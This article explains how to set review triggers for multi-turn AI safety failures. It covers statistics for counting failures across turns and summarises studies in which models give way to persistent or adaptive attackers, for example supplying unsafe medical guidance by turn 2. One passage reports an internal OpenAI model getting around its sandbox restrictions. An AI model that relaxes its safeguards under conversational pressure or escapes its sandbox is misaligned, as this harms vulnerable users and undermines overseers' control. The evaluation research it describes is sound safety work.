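# When Multi-Turn Failure Rates Should Trigger a Safety Review of an AI Model

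## What a review trigger compares, and how failures are counted

Developers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for safety before releasing them. In the most widely used tests, the model gives one answer to one prompt, and a grader (a person or another model) decides whether the answer violates a stated safety criterion. An answer that violates it counts as a failure. But many people who use chatbots object to the answer, rephrase and ask again, sometimes for hours.

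In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, offer an answer that goes against the safeguards. At the time, the parents of a 16-year-old were accusing ChatGPT of having assisted in their son's suicide, and an OpenAI spokesperson repeated the statement about its safeguards for Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

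A review trigger is a rule, written in advance, for when a model's failures over conversations are frequent and certain enough that someone must re-examine the model. It needs numbers such as the failure rates for short and long exchanges and the length at which problems begin, none of which OpenAI's post gave.

### Single prompts and conversations

A single-turn test has one prompt and one answer, while in a multi-turn test the model answers a series of messages, and each answer becomes part of what it reads next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has results from both. (A system card is a developer's published report of its test results at release.) The single-turn test used prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and Anthropic reported the share that the model answered harmlessly. For the multi-turn test,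 Anthropic's policy experts described a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. Anthropic then reported the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

On suicide and self-harm, the model scored 99.30% in the single-turn test and 60% in the multi-turn test. The corresponding failure rates, 0.7% and 40%, are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of whole conversations. The requests and the user's behaviour also differ between the tests. The scores also depend on the configuration. Anthropic got these figures without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's messages. With the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat site, the same model scored 100% and 94%.

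Anthropic's reviewers also reported that, in extended conversations, the model sometimes helped before it had established the user's intent and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Single-turn tests can't catch the second failure, because the model answers only once.

Conversations are expensive to run and grade, so testers usually have far fewer of them than single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested each of 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 97 conversations. The single-turn score is precise and cheaper to obtain, while the multi-turn score is closer to real use but much noisier. A team that sees a single-turn score of 99.30% and a multi-turn score of 60% a week before launch can always find reasons to discount the multi-turn score. A rule that sets beforehand how large a gap between the two scores calls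 for a review leaves less room to do that.

### The parts of a trigger

A review trigger specifies a measured quantity, a baseline to compare it with, a threshold, and the action that follows when the quantity crosses the threshold. For example, Conley and Chang propose that someone review a model by hand before deployment if its attack success rate (the share of adversarial attempts that end in a failure) differs by more than 15 percentage points between single-turn and multi-turn testing.

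The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the threshold. Anthropic's multi-turn score of 60% is 39 points below the same model's single-turn score, so a rule like Cisco's would trigger a review. It is also a small improvement on the 54% multi-turn score of the preceding model, Mythos 5, so a rule that looks for regressions would not. A regression rule cannot detect a weakness that the old and new models share, while a gap rule responds to anything that a conversation adds, including the extra chances to fail that come with five turns. A tester can account for those extra chances with a resampling control, which gives the model as many fresh, separate attempts as the conversation has turns. A fixed ceiling, such as failure in no more than 5% of conversations, needs no comparison arm, but somebody has to justify the percentage chosen.

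A result is hard to use without its baseline. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe-response performance by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that is a relative gain, the rate of safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving four in ten conversations failing, or from 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten.

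The threshold should be based on a margin, the smallest difference in failure rate that the developer thinks warrants a review. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the data, because almost any observed difference can look tolerable afterwards. The rule should also specify what the review involves and who carries it out, since "review" can mean reading transcripts for an hour or halting the release.

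### Before release, after an update, during use

A developer can apply a trigger at three moments, and the available baselines differ at each. Before release, the tester controls the script, the number of conversations and the grader, but the tests are less realistic. Developers deliberately fill them with hard cases, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average production traffic. A pre-release threshold of 10% therefore applies only to a particular test set and does not mean that one in ten real conversations goes wrong.

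After an update, the older version is the natural baseline. In an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version launched on 3 October. The tester has to run both versions through the same test with the same grader rather than reuse the old score, because graders, data sets and policies change over time. OpenAI advises in its Astra card against comparing the card's figures directly with those in earlier cards.

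Unscripted use reveals failures that nobody wrote a test for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from 2026 involving an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. Staff observed unwanted actions that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, including the model getting around the restrictions on its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session, and then restored limited access. This was a full review, and by OpenAI's account it began because people noticed something wrong. The company mentions no numerical threshold.

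### Three ways to count

Suppose a tester runs 100 five-turn conversations. The first failure comes at turn 1 in two of them, turn 2 in three, turn 3 in five, turn 4 in six and turn 5 in four. The other 80 never fail. Assume for now that each of the 20 failing conversations contains exactly one failure.

| Turn | Conversations free of failure before the turn | First failures at the turn | Failure rate per answer | Hazard | Any-turn failure rate so far |
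|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 98 | 3 | 3% | 3.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 90 | 6 | 6% | 6.7% | 16% |
| 5 | 84 | 4 | 4% | 4.8% | 20% |

The failure rate per answer is the share of all answers that fail, which over the whole test is 20 out of 500, or 4%. The any-turn failure rate is the share of conversations with at least one failure, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The hazard at a given turn is the chance that a conversation with no earlier failure fails at that turn. Its denominator shrinks as conversations fail, so at turn 4 it is 6 out of 90, or about 6.7%. A report on the same transcripts could therefore correctly give a failure rate of 4%, a failure rate of 20%, or a risk that more than triples between turn 1 and turn 4.

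Hazard and any-turn failure rate carry the same information in different forms. Write h(t) for the hazard at turn t. The share of conversations that survive t turns without a failure is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the any-turn failure rate is 1 − S(t). With the hazards in the table, S(5) = 0.980 × 0.969 × 0.947 × 0.933 × 0.952, which is 0.80. *Time-to-Inconsistency*, a conference submission on whether nine models keep to a correct answer while a user pushes back, uses this same pair of definitions over eight rounds. Its failures are factual reversals, but the bookkeeping is identical.

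The any-turn failure rate is closest to what an affected person would care about, since one bad answer may be enough to cause harm. However, it can only rise as a conversation gets longer. The model in the table has a rate of 2% after one turn and 20% after five, so the rate means little without the number of turns. The hazard better shows whether the model becomes more likely to fail as a conversation goes on, but a falling hazard does not prove that later turns are safer, because the hardest conversations tend to fail early and the easier ones remain.

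The failure rate per answer depends on what happens after a conversation's first failure. If every failing conversation in the example kept failing to the end, 53 of the 500 answers would be failures, and the rate would rise from 4% to 10.6%, while the any-turn rate and the hazards would not change.

### One data set, several headlines

The three counts can differ much more in real data. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on the same 500 fixed three-turn conversations. In each conversation, the user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it without a doctor, and follows up twice. An automated grader marked 26.4% of the answers unsafe at turn 1, 63.0% at turn 2 and 53.1% at turn 3. The per-answer failure rate over the whole test was 47.5%, and the any-turn failure rate was 71.6%.

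The hazard was much lower at turn 3 than at turn 2. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first answer, 1,565 (53.7%) failed at turn 2. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 (16.6%) failed at turn 3. The rate per turn was nearly as high at turn 3 as at turn 2 because most of the unsafe answers at turn 3 came from conversations that had already failed. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at turn 2, 495 returned to a safe answer at turn 3. They still count as failures under the any-turn rate, and should, because the user had already received the unsafe guidance.

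Adding up the rates per turn does not help either, since the sum here is 142.5%. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models for multi-turn safety, gives the general rule that the chance of at least one unsafe answer is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. The two are equal only when no conversation fails twice, as in the invented example above.

Published multi-turn figures use different units. Conley and Chang's multi-turn rate of 24.68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is the share of attacks that succeeded, and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation (6,986 in 1,456). If every conversation had the same number of attacks, the share of conversations with at least one successful attack would be at least 24.68% and might be much higher. OpenAI uses a stricter count in its tests of GPT-6 Astra against adaptive multi-turn attackers. The model succeeds for a budget of n attempts only if it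 avoids unsafe assistance in all n, so its score cannot rise as n grows. A 15-point threshold set for one of these counts has no clear meaning for another.

Every failure count depends on where the line between failure and success is drawn. Jamil and Schmitt use a middle label for answers that disclose relevant medication information without recommending anything, and they run their analysis both with those answers counted as failures and with them counted as successes. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, counts a turn as a failure when its safety score is below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the comparison between models held when the researchers moved that cutoff. Anyone who proposes a trigger should make the same check, because if it fires at one reasonable cutoff but not at a neighbouring one, the result depends on the choice of cutoff.

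### Conversations that end early

A conversation may end before the model fails because the user leaves, the connection drops, or the test reaches its last planned turn. The tester then knows only that no failure had happened up to that point, and statisticians call such an observation right-censored. This applies even to completed tests, since a model with no failures in 10 turns may still fail at turn 11. Tests ended after 8 rounds in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, 10 turns in *SaFeR-Steer* and 20 steps in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026).

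Another 100 conversations have the same underlying hazards as in the table, but users can leave. Two conversations fail at turn 1 and three at turn 2. Then 38 users leave, so 57 conversations reach turn 3, where three fail. Nine more users leave, so 45 conversations reach turn 4, where three fail. Of the 42 that reach turn 5, two fail. The tester has seen 13 failures in total.

If the tester counts every departed user as a success, the any-turn failure rate is 13 out of 100, or 13%. If the tester throws the departed users out, it is 13 out of 53, or 24.5%. Both are wrong, because the true five-turn rate is 20% by construction. The remedy is to let each conversation count for as long as it lasted. Divide the failures at each turn by the conversations still running at that turn, and multiply the results together as before:

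(1 − 2/100) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 3/57) × (1 − 3/45) × (1 − 2/42) = 0.80.

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *SaFeR-Steer* and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* both use, and it recovers the 20%.

It does so only if the users who left faced the same risk as those who stayed, which is doubtful in live use. If people give up after a firm refusal, the conversations that continue are disproportionately those in which the model was already giving way, and the estimate comes out too high. It comes out too low if people leave just before a failure that a few more messages would have produced. No formula corrects this, so a trigger for live data should at least require a record of how many conversations ended at each turn, and why.

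*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* adds a useful single-number summary, the restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of turns up to the first failure or the end of the test, whichever comes first. For the 100 full-length conversations in the table, it is 4.67 out of a possible 5.

### The statistical terms

Every rate so far comes from a sample, and another sample would give a different rate. A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well; a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95 out of 100 repetitions. For an observed rate p among n separate conversations, Conley and Chang use the common approximation p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 failures among 100 conversations, that gives 12% to 28%. Anthropic reports ±14 points for both its 60% and the 54% for Mythos 5, so the apparent improvement of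 6 points could easily be chance. The hazard at turn 5 in the table is based on four failures among 84 conversations, and its interval runs from nearly zero to about 9%, so the drop from 6.7% to 4.8% is not evidence that the danger decreases.

The other terms describe the trigger, not the model. Suppose the baseline is an any-turn failure rate of 10%, and the rule orders a review when 16 or more out of 100 conversations fail. If the true rate is still 10%, chance alone will trigger a review about 4% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. If the true rate has doubled to 20%, the rule orders a review about 87% of the time, which is its power. The other 13% are missed detections. Power depends on the size of the increase. For a rise to only 15%, the same rule has a power of 43%, so it misses the increase more than half the time.

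Raising the threshold from 16 failures to 20 lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.2%, but it also lowers the power to detect a doubled failure rate to 54%. For a given baseline rate and a given increase over it, only using more conversations improves both at once.

Detection delay is the time, or the amount of data, that passes between a real departure and the alarm. If a team applies the 16-failure rule to a new sample every week and the true rate has risen to 15%, the alarm will take an average of 2.3 checks to go off. If nothing is wrong, the team should expect about two false alarms a year.

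### Three things called repeated use

People say that a model fails "under repeated use" and mean quite different situations by it.

In the simplest case, someone repeats the same prompt in fresh sessions. The model has no record of earlier attempts, so the attempts differ only because of randomness in how it generates answers. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measures the number of attempts until the first unsafe answer. This number is often censored, meaning that testing ends before an unsafe answer appears. The chance of an unsafe answer to a given prompt may be one in a million, while a tester may be able to run only ten attempts. For most such prompts, the tester sees no failure and has to estimate the risk by other means.

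A conversation differs from repeated fresh attempts at one prompt because its history accumulates. *TRACE* expresses the chance of an unsafe answer at turn t as an average over the histories that lead up to that turn, including the model's own earlier answers. At turn 3, the model can read a small concession or a refusal it made at turn 2. The hazard can therefore rise or fall from turn to turn, whereas it stays constant across fresh attempts. OpenAI's August 2025 statement was about this accumulated history, so no number of fresh attempts can confirm or refute it.

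The third situation is a product with many users over months. The changes here are largely outside the model: who the users are, what they ask about, and which version is running. The unit of counting matters again. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of weekly users, but 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a ratio of seven to one. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%, a ratio of five to one. These are estimates of how often the topics arise, not how often the model fails, but they show that no fixed factor converts one count into the other.

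Some risks become visible only across several conversations with the same person. As OpenAI described in May 2026, a person may show subtle signs of harmful intent in one chat and make a related request in another, where it looks harmless by itself. OpenAI responded by giving the model short notes on earlier safety-relevant context. A grader who reads these chats separately would pass both, so the any-turn failure rate would count them as two safe conversations.

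## What studies comparing the two kinds of test have found

Several research groups have given the same models both single-turn and multi-turn safety tests, and most found more failures in conversations than on single prompts. The increase varies widely between models and between tests of the same model. A few models did better in conversation.

### How far the two scores differ

In the largest comparison, a Cisco report of May 2026, Conley and Chang gave the same 2,006 single prompts to 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They also tested the models in conversations, where the attacker could react to the model's answers, for instance by rewording a refused request. The models ran without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would add.

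Single-turn attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows the eight models whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
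| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

From single-turn to multi-turn tests, failure rates rose by more than 15 percentage points for five models and fell by 26 to 35 points for the three Amazon Nova models. The six models missing from the table all had multi-turn rates between 12% and 17%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose by 9 points, which is a fivefold increase, so how one judges the change depends on whether one uses the difference or the ratio.

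Chance does not explain the large differences. Each model faced about 466 attacks on average. If the attacks were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would be about ±4 points, but several attacks shared a conversation, so they were not independent. In the worst case, all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, which reduces the effective sample size to about 97 conversations and widens the interval to about ±9 points. Chance would not explain GPT-5.4's 22-point rise even then, although the true rise could be below 15 points.

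A more serious doubt is whether the single prompts and the conversations had the same goals, which the report never states. If the conversations had goals that models guard against less well, some of the rise is not due to conversation. Cisco's team also chose prompts partly for their high success rates, so the figures describe these attacks and not everyday use. Conley and Chang relied on the success labels already in the data and did not regrade any answers.

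Amazon's Nova Micro failed on 65% of single prompts but only 31% of multi-turn attacks. The single-turn test may include prompt templates that the Nova models are especially vulnerable to and that the multi-turn attacks do not use. Or the models may become more cautious when an attacker persists, as a Claude model did in a study described below. The published rates are consistent with both explanations.

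Comparisons within one bank are more reliable. Grok 4.1 Fast can run with or without reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and both configurations were tested on the same two banks. The multi-turn failure rate was 88.30% without reasoning and 43.47% with it, and the single-turn rate was 34.15% without reasoning and 23.98% with it. A customer who tests one configuration therefore learns little about the risk of deploying the other.

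The success of multi-turn attacks depended more on the model than on the type of attack. Conley and Chang sorted the attacks into five strategies, whose average success rates across all models ranged from 20.04% to 29.89%. Within each strategy, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. The breakdown by topic is much less reliable, because most combinations of model and topic were tested with five attacks, so one more success would raise the rate by 20 points.

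In a blog post about the report, Cisco compares it with an earlier study of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models' multi-turn failure rates were two to ten times their single-turn rates and reached 92.78% for Mistral Large-2. Cisco adds that the gap between the two rates tended to be wider for companies that publicly emphasise capability than for those that emphasise safety. This is better read as an impression than a finding, because the post gives no measure of emphasis.

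Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released newer models. Anthropic's own scores for Claude Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm suggest that the difference persists, although the single-turn prompts and the multi-turn conversations again differ in content.

A model can become safer even as the gap between its single-turn and multi-turn safety scores widens. *SaFeR-Steer* reports results for a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before and after several kinds of safety training. Training it on single prompts from a data set called TIS raised its single-turn score from 48.30% to 73.20% and its multi-turn score from 12.55% to 26.94%, but the gap grew from 36 points to 46. Judged only by the gap, the safer version would seem more worrying. Training on conversations, the paper's proposed method, raised the scores to 81.84% and 55.58% and narrowed the gap to 26 points.

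The size of these gaps depends partly on the scoring. A single answer passes only with the highest safety mark, while a conversation passes on its average marks for safety and helpfulness. The comparison between versions of the model is more reliable because the same two criteria applied to each version.

### What the first answer predicts

Two medical studies avoid the problem of unequal content, because every conversation opens with the prompt that serves as the single-turn test.

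TAF-MED (August 2026), the test involving users who intend to treat a serious illness themselves, used the same messages for every model, regardless of its answers. Jamil and Schmitt found that 61.4% of the conversations that began with a safe answer failed later, and the rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Unsafe at turn 1 | Unsafe at turn 2 | Unsafe at turn 3 | Any-turn failure rate | Later failure after a safe first answer |
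|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 79.5% |
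| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The turn-1 score predicts fairly well which models do worse later, but not how much worse. Ranking the models by unsafe first answers gives a similar order to ranking them by later failure (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders), with four of the 28 pairs swapping places. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same turn-1 score, and their any-turn failure rates differ by 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first answers than GPT-5.4 Mini but went on to fail in nearly every conversation.

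The result also depends on what the user asks next. After a safe first answer, 79.9% of follow-ups asking what other people do in this situation got an unsafe reply, compared with 21.5% of those about getting medicine from a pharmacy. A test with a different mix of follow-ups would have produced a different overall failure rate.

Many of these failures could not occur in a single-turn test. A question about what doctors usually prescribe for an infection is harmless on its own, but Jamil and Schmitt count a specific answer as unsafe because the user has already announced a plan to do without a doctor. Random variation between attempts probably explains little here, since the researchers set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible wherever the provider allowed it.

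The TAF-MED user is persistent but uses no special tactics. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested users who do use them. It took 466 questions that a patient might ask, each calling for a cautious answer or a refusal, and extended each one to four turns. A grading model scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as unsafe. In one version, the follow-ups were the same prewritten persuasion attempts in every run. In another, an attacking model kept the order of tactics but adapted the wording. In the live version, the attacking model, GPT-4o-mini, chose its own tactics based on the conversation so far.

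| Model tested | Attacker | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Prewritten messages | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed tactics, adapted wording | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Live | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Under live attack, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers to 35% of the opening questions and to nearly 80% of the messages at turn 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate started at about the same level and then fell. The difference between the two models at turn 1 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), but at turn 4 GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 19 times Claude's. Sheoran and Hao read the transcripts and found that Claude explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its answers at turn 1 and in 38.8% at turn 4. GPT-4.1-mini gave in under much less pressure,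 since about half of the attacker's messages at turn 2 simply restated the request.

The factor of 19 compares failure rates at a single turn. The gap is much smaller when counting conversations with a failure at any turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 31.8% of conversations at turn 1, so its any-turn rate is at least 31.8%. GPT-4.1-mini's any-turn rate cannot exceed 100%, so it is at most about 3.1 times Claude's. The drop in Claude's failure rate at later turns is still a good sign of how it handles pressure.

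The rate of unsafe answers rose even more on some topics than it did on average. In the live attack on GPT-4.1-mini, it rose from 6.1% at turn 1 to 61.6% at turn 4 for questions inviting harmful medical advice, and from 15.0% to 83.8% for health misinformation. For questions inviting a diagnosis, it rose from 69.7% to 84.8%. A team that used single-turn scores to decide which topics needed a multi-turn test would have skipped the topics with the largest increases.

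The choice of attacker also affects the results. With the same model and opening questions, the live attacker produced a turn-4 rate about 20 points higher than the prewritten messages did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's unsafe rate at turn 2 was 49.4% when another copy of Claude played the attacker, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini did.

The later turns of that run are unusable because the attacking Claude refused to write 32.2% of its messages at turn 3 and 53.9% at turn 4. The test software passed each refusal on to the tested model as if a user had written it, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. The turn-2 figure also includes 37 such refusals among 466 messages. Anyone who automates a multi-turn test should check for these refusals before comparing the result with a threshold.

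Four models appear in both Cisco's study and TAF-MED, which allows a rough check on whether multi-turn tests agree. In Cisco's test, GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest multi-turn rate (12.18%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (13.36%), Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20%) and GPT-5.4 (24.68%). In TAF-MED, the last three keep that order, but GPT-5.4 Mini is worst, with failures in 80.8% of conversations. The change in rank is more informative than the difference in rates, which are not comparable because Cisco counts attacks and TAF-MED counts conversations. A good result in one multi-turn test, like a good single-turn result, does not establish that a model is robust in conversation generally.

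### Long conversations without an attacker

In all these tests, the later messages add pressure as well as length. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of length without an attacker. They generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models, cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full length, and asked the same test questions at every point. Only the preceding history changes, so a difference in the answers must come from it. Each long dialogue can also be reused for hundreds of questions, which avoids generating a new one for each.

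The safety questions came from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a Python script. It measures how often a model refuses each kind.

The models played one of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, or no character. The user interviewed the character in half of the dialogues and, in the other half, brought tasks that real people had given to chatbots, such as planning a trip. At the start, models playing a character complied with unsafe requests more often than the same models without one. As the dialogues went on, they refused more of these requests and came to resemble the models without a character. In the interviews, unnecessary refusals also rose. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing a character called Mary Sibley, answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show when no dialogue came before it, but refused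 the same question after 102 rounds.

This finding is compatible with OpenAI's warning that safeguards can weaken in long interactions, although the two seem opposed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the accumulating dialogue dilutes the character description given at the start, and the model returns to its default behaviour. Here the description had made the model less safe, so losing it made the model safer. By the same logic, a product that relies on its system prompt for safety could become less safe as a conversation grows. The study did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to run long test conversations with the product's own system prompt in place, particularly since Anthropic's chat-site prompt made a large difference to its multi-turn score.

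### How the risk changes from turn to turn

In both medical tests, the sharpest change came at turn 2. At least 91% of the TAF-MED conversations that failed had done so by then. GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate under live attack jumped at turn 2 and then stayed level. Two turns would have revealed most of the problem in these tests and used fewer resources than three or four.

Factual reversals follow another pattern. *Time-to-Inconsistency* starts from 700 questions in 39 academic subjects and challenges the model's correct answers. In a test set of 140 conversations, 88 ended in a reversal, at round 5.7 on average. If the risk of reversal had been the same in every round, they would have come at round 3.9 on average, so the risk was higher in later rounds. The challenges range from an open question to an appeal to expert opinion, so the rise may partly reflect which challenges came late.

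The submission also reports that a sharp change of subject from one user message to the next went with a much higher risk of reversal. For GPT-4o, each one-unit increase in the measure of change multiplied the estimated hazard by about 4.7. A larger total change since the start of the conversation appeared to protect the model, which the submission interprets as adaptation.

There are two reasons to distrust the protective effect. First, the total can only grow as a conversation continues, and the statistical model that the submission uses to confirm the effect summarises each conversation as a whole, so longer conversations will tend to have larger totals. Second, the submission also reports that the quarter of conversations with the largest totals failed early, after a median of 4.2 rounds, while the low-risk group lasted nearly the full eight. That contradicts a protective effect. The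 finding about sharp changes does not have this problem, but it concerns correct answers to exam questions, and refusals of harmful requests may not behave in the same way.

*SaFeR-Steer* tracks unsafe answers over conversations of up to ten turns. Its Kaplan–Meier curves for the untrained Qwen models fall quickly, often below one half, meaning that more than half of the conversations have had a failure. The curves for the models trained on conversations stay higher on all five test sets, for both model sizes. However, the tests introduce risky content at arbitrary turns after a harmless opening, so the turn at which a curve drops depends partly on where that content appears. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the shape of either curve.

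The hazard rose in one study and fell after turn 2 in another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's unsafe rate declined throughout. These studies therefore don't give developers a standard curve to test a model against. To apply a rule about the risk at turn 10, a developer needs a test that reaches turn 10, with enough conversations still free of failure at that point to estimate the hazard.

### What is missing on ordinary users

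Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people, or programs simulating them, try to make the model fail. It is the right evidence for deciding whether a determined attacker can get past a model's safeguards, but it provides little information about how often the model fails users who have long conversations with it and aren't trying to make it fail.

TAF-MED is closer to ordinary use. Its user wants help that the model should withhold, but asks plausible follow-up questions and never adapts to the model's defences. Two physicians reviewed all 500 scenarios for realism. However, a language model wrote the scenarios, every user states a dangerous intention in the first message, and every conversation continues to turn 3. Real patients may reveal an intention gradually, change their minds, or follow the model's advice and leave. Jamil and Schmitt therefore present their rates as vulnerability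 under the test's conditions, not as estimates of real-world harm.

The persona study uses requests from real people in half of its dialogues, but its unsafe questions come from a test suite and are unrelated to the preceding conversation. Its full dialogues are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A developer can learn from this how rare such lengths are in one data set, but not what happens to the people who reach them.

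None of these studies measures failures by turn in conversations that people had for their own purposes, so they don't cover the situation OpenAI described in August 2025, in which a person in distress talks to a chatbot for hours. A developer can use the attack studies to design a test before release, but has no published basis for using them to set an alarm threshold for live use.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It studied how well models perform ordinary tasks over several turns, not whether they refuse harmful requests. According to the summary in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, models perform worse than in a single turn, mainly because their answers become less consistent. Models settle on a conclusion too early and then rely on their own mistaken intermediate answers.

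This evidence about capability makes it plausible that a model could also lose track of a safety-relevant fact from an earlier message, but it does not show that safeguards fail. In the persona study's task dialogues, the quality of answers to general instructions first rose and then declined in the later rounds, while refusals of unsafe requests increased. This is a reason not to equate a decline in capability with a failure of safeguards.

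## What a single-prompt score already predicts for repeated attempts

A model has five chances to fail in a five-turn conversation and one in a single-turn test, so it would fail in a larger share of conversations than of single prompts even if nothing in the conversation affected it. Evaluators need to know how much of the increase the extra chances alone would produce before they conclude that conversation weakens a model's safeguards.

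### Independent attempts

Suppose a model fails on a prompt with probability p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds on the next. The model gets through one attempt without a failure with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through k with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

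If a conversation's hazard stays at p for all k turns, its any-turn failure rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is small, this is slightly below k × p, so a 2% failure rate per attempt becomes 9.6% over five attempts.

The table below applies the formula to the single-turn rates in Cisco's study, with k = 5. This value is only illustrative, and relying on the comparison would first require checking how many turns Cisco's attacks had. The last column does not depend on k. It gives the number of independent attempts that would produce the observed multi-turn rate, calculated as ln(1 − multi-turn rate) ÷ ln(1 − single-turn rate).

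| Model | Single-turn rate | Predicted for five attempts | Observed multi-turn rate | Attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 10.5% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 21.6% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 13.0% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 63.2% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 87.6% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 74.6% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
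| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 99.5% | 30.85% | 0.4 |

Five independent attempts account for nearly all of the multi-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. The raw increase can be misleading, as Grok's result shows. Its rate rose by 54 points, the second-largest increase in the study, but the formula predicts a rise of more than 53. GPT-5.4's rate rose by only 22 points, but it takes about ten independent attempts to account for that. If five is the right number, GPT-5.4 is the model whose behaviour in conversation most needs explaining. Even the largest plausible error in its multi-turn rate, about 9 points, would not bring it down to the 13% that five attempts predict.

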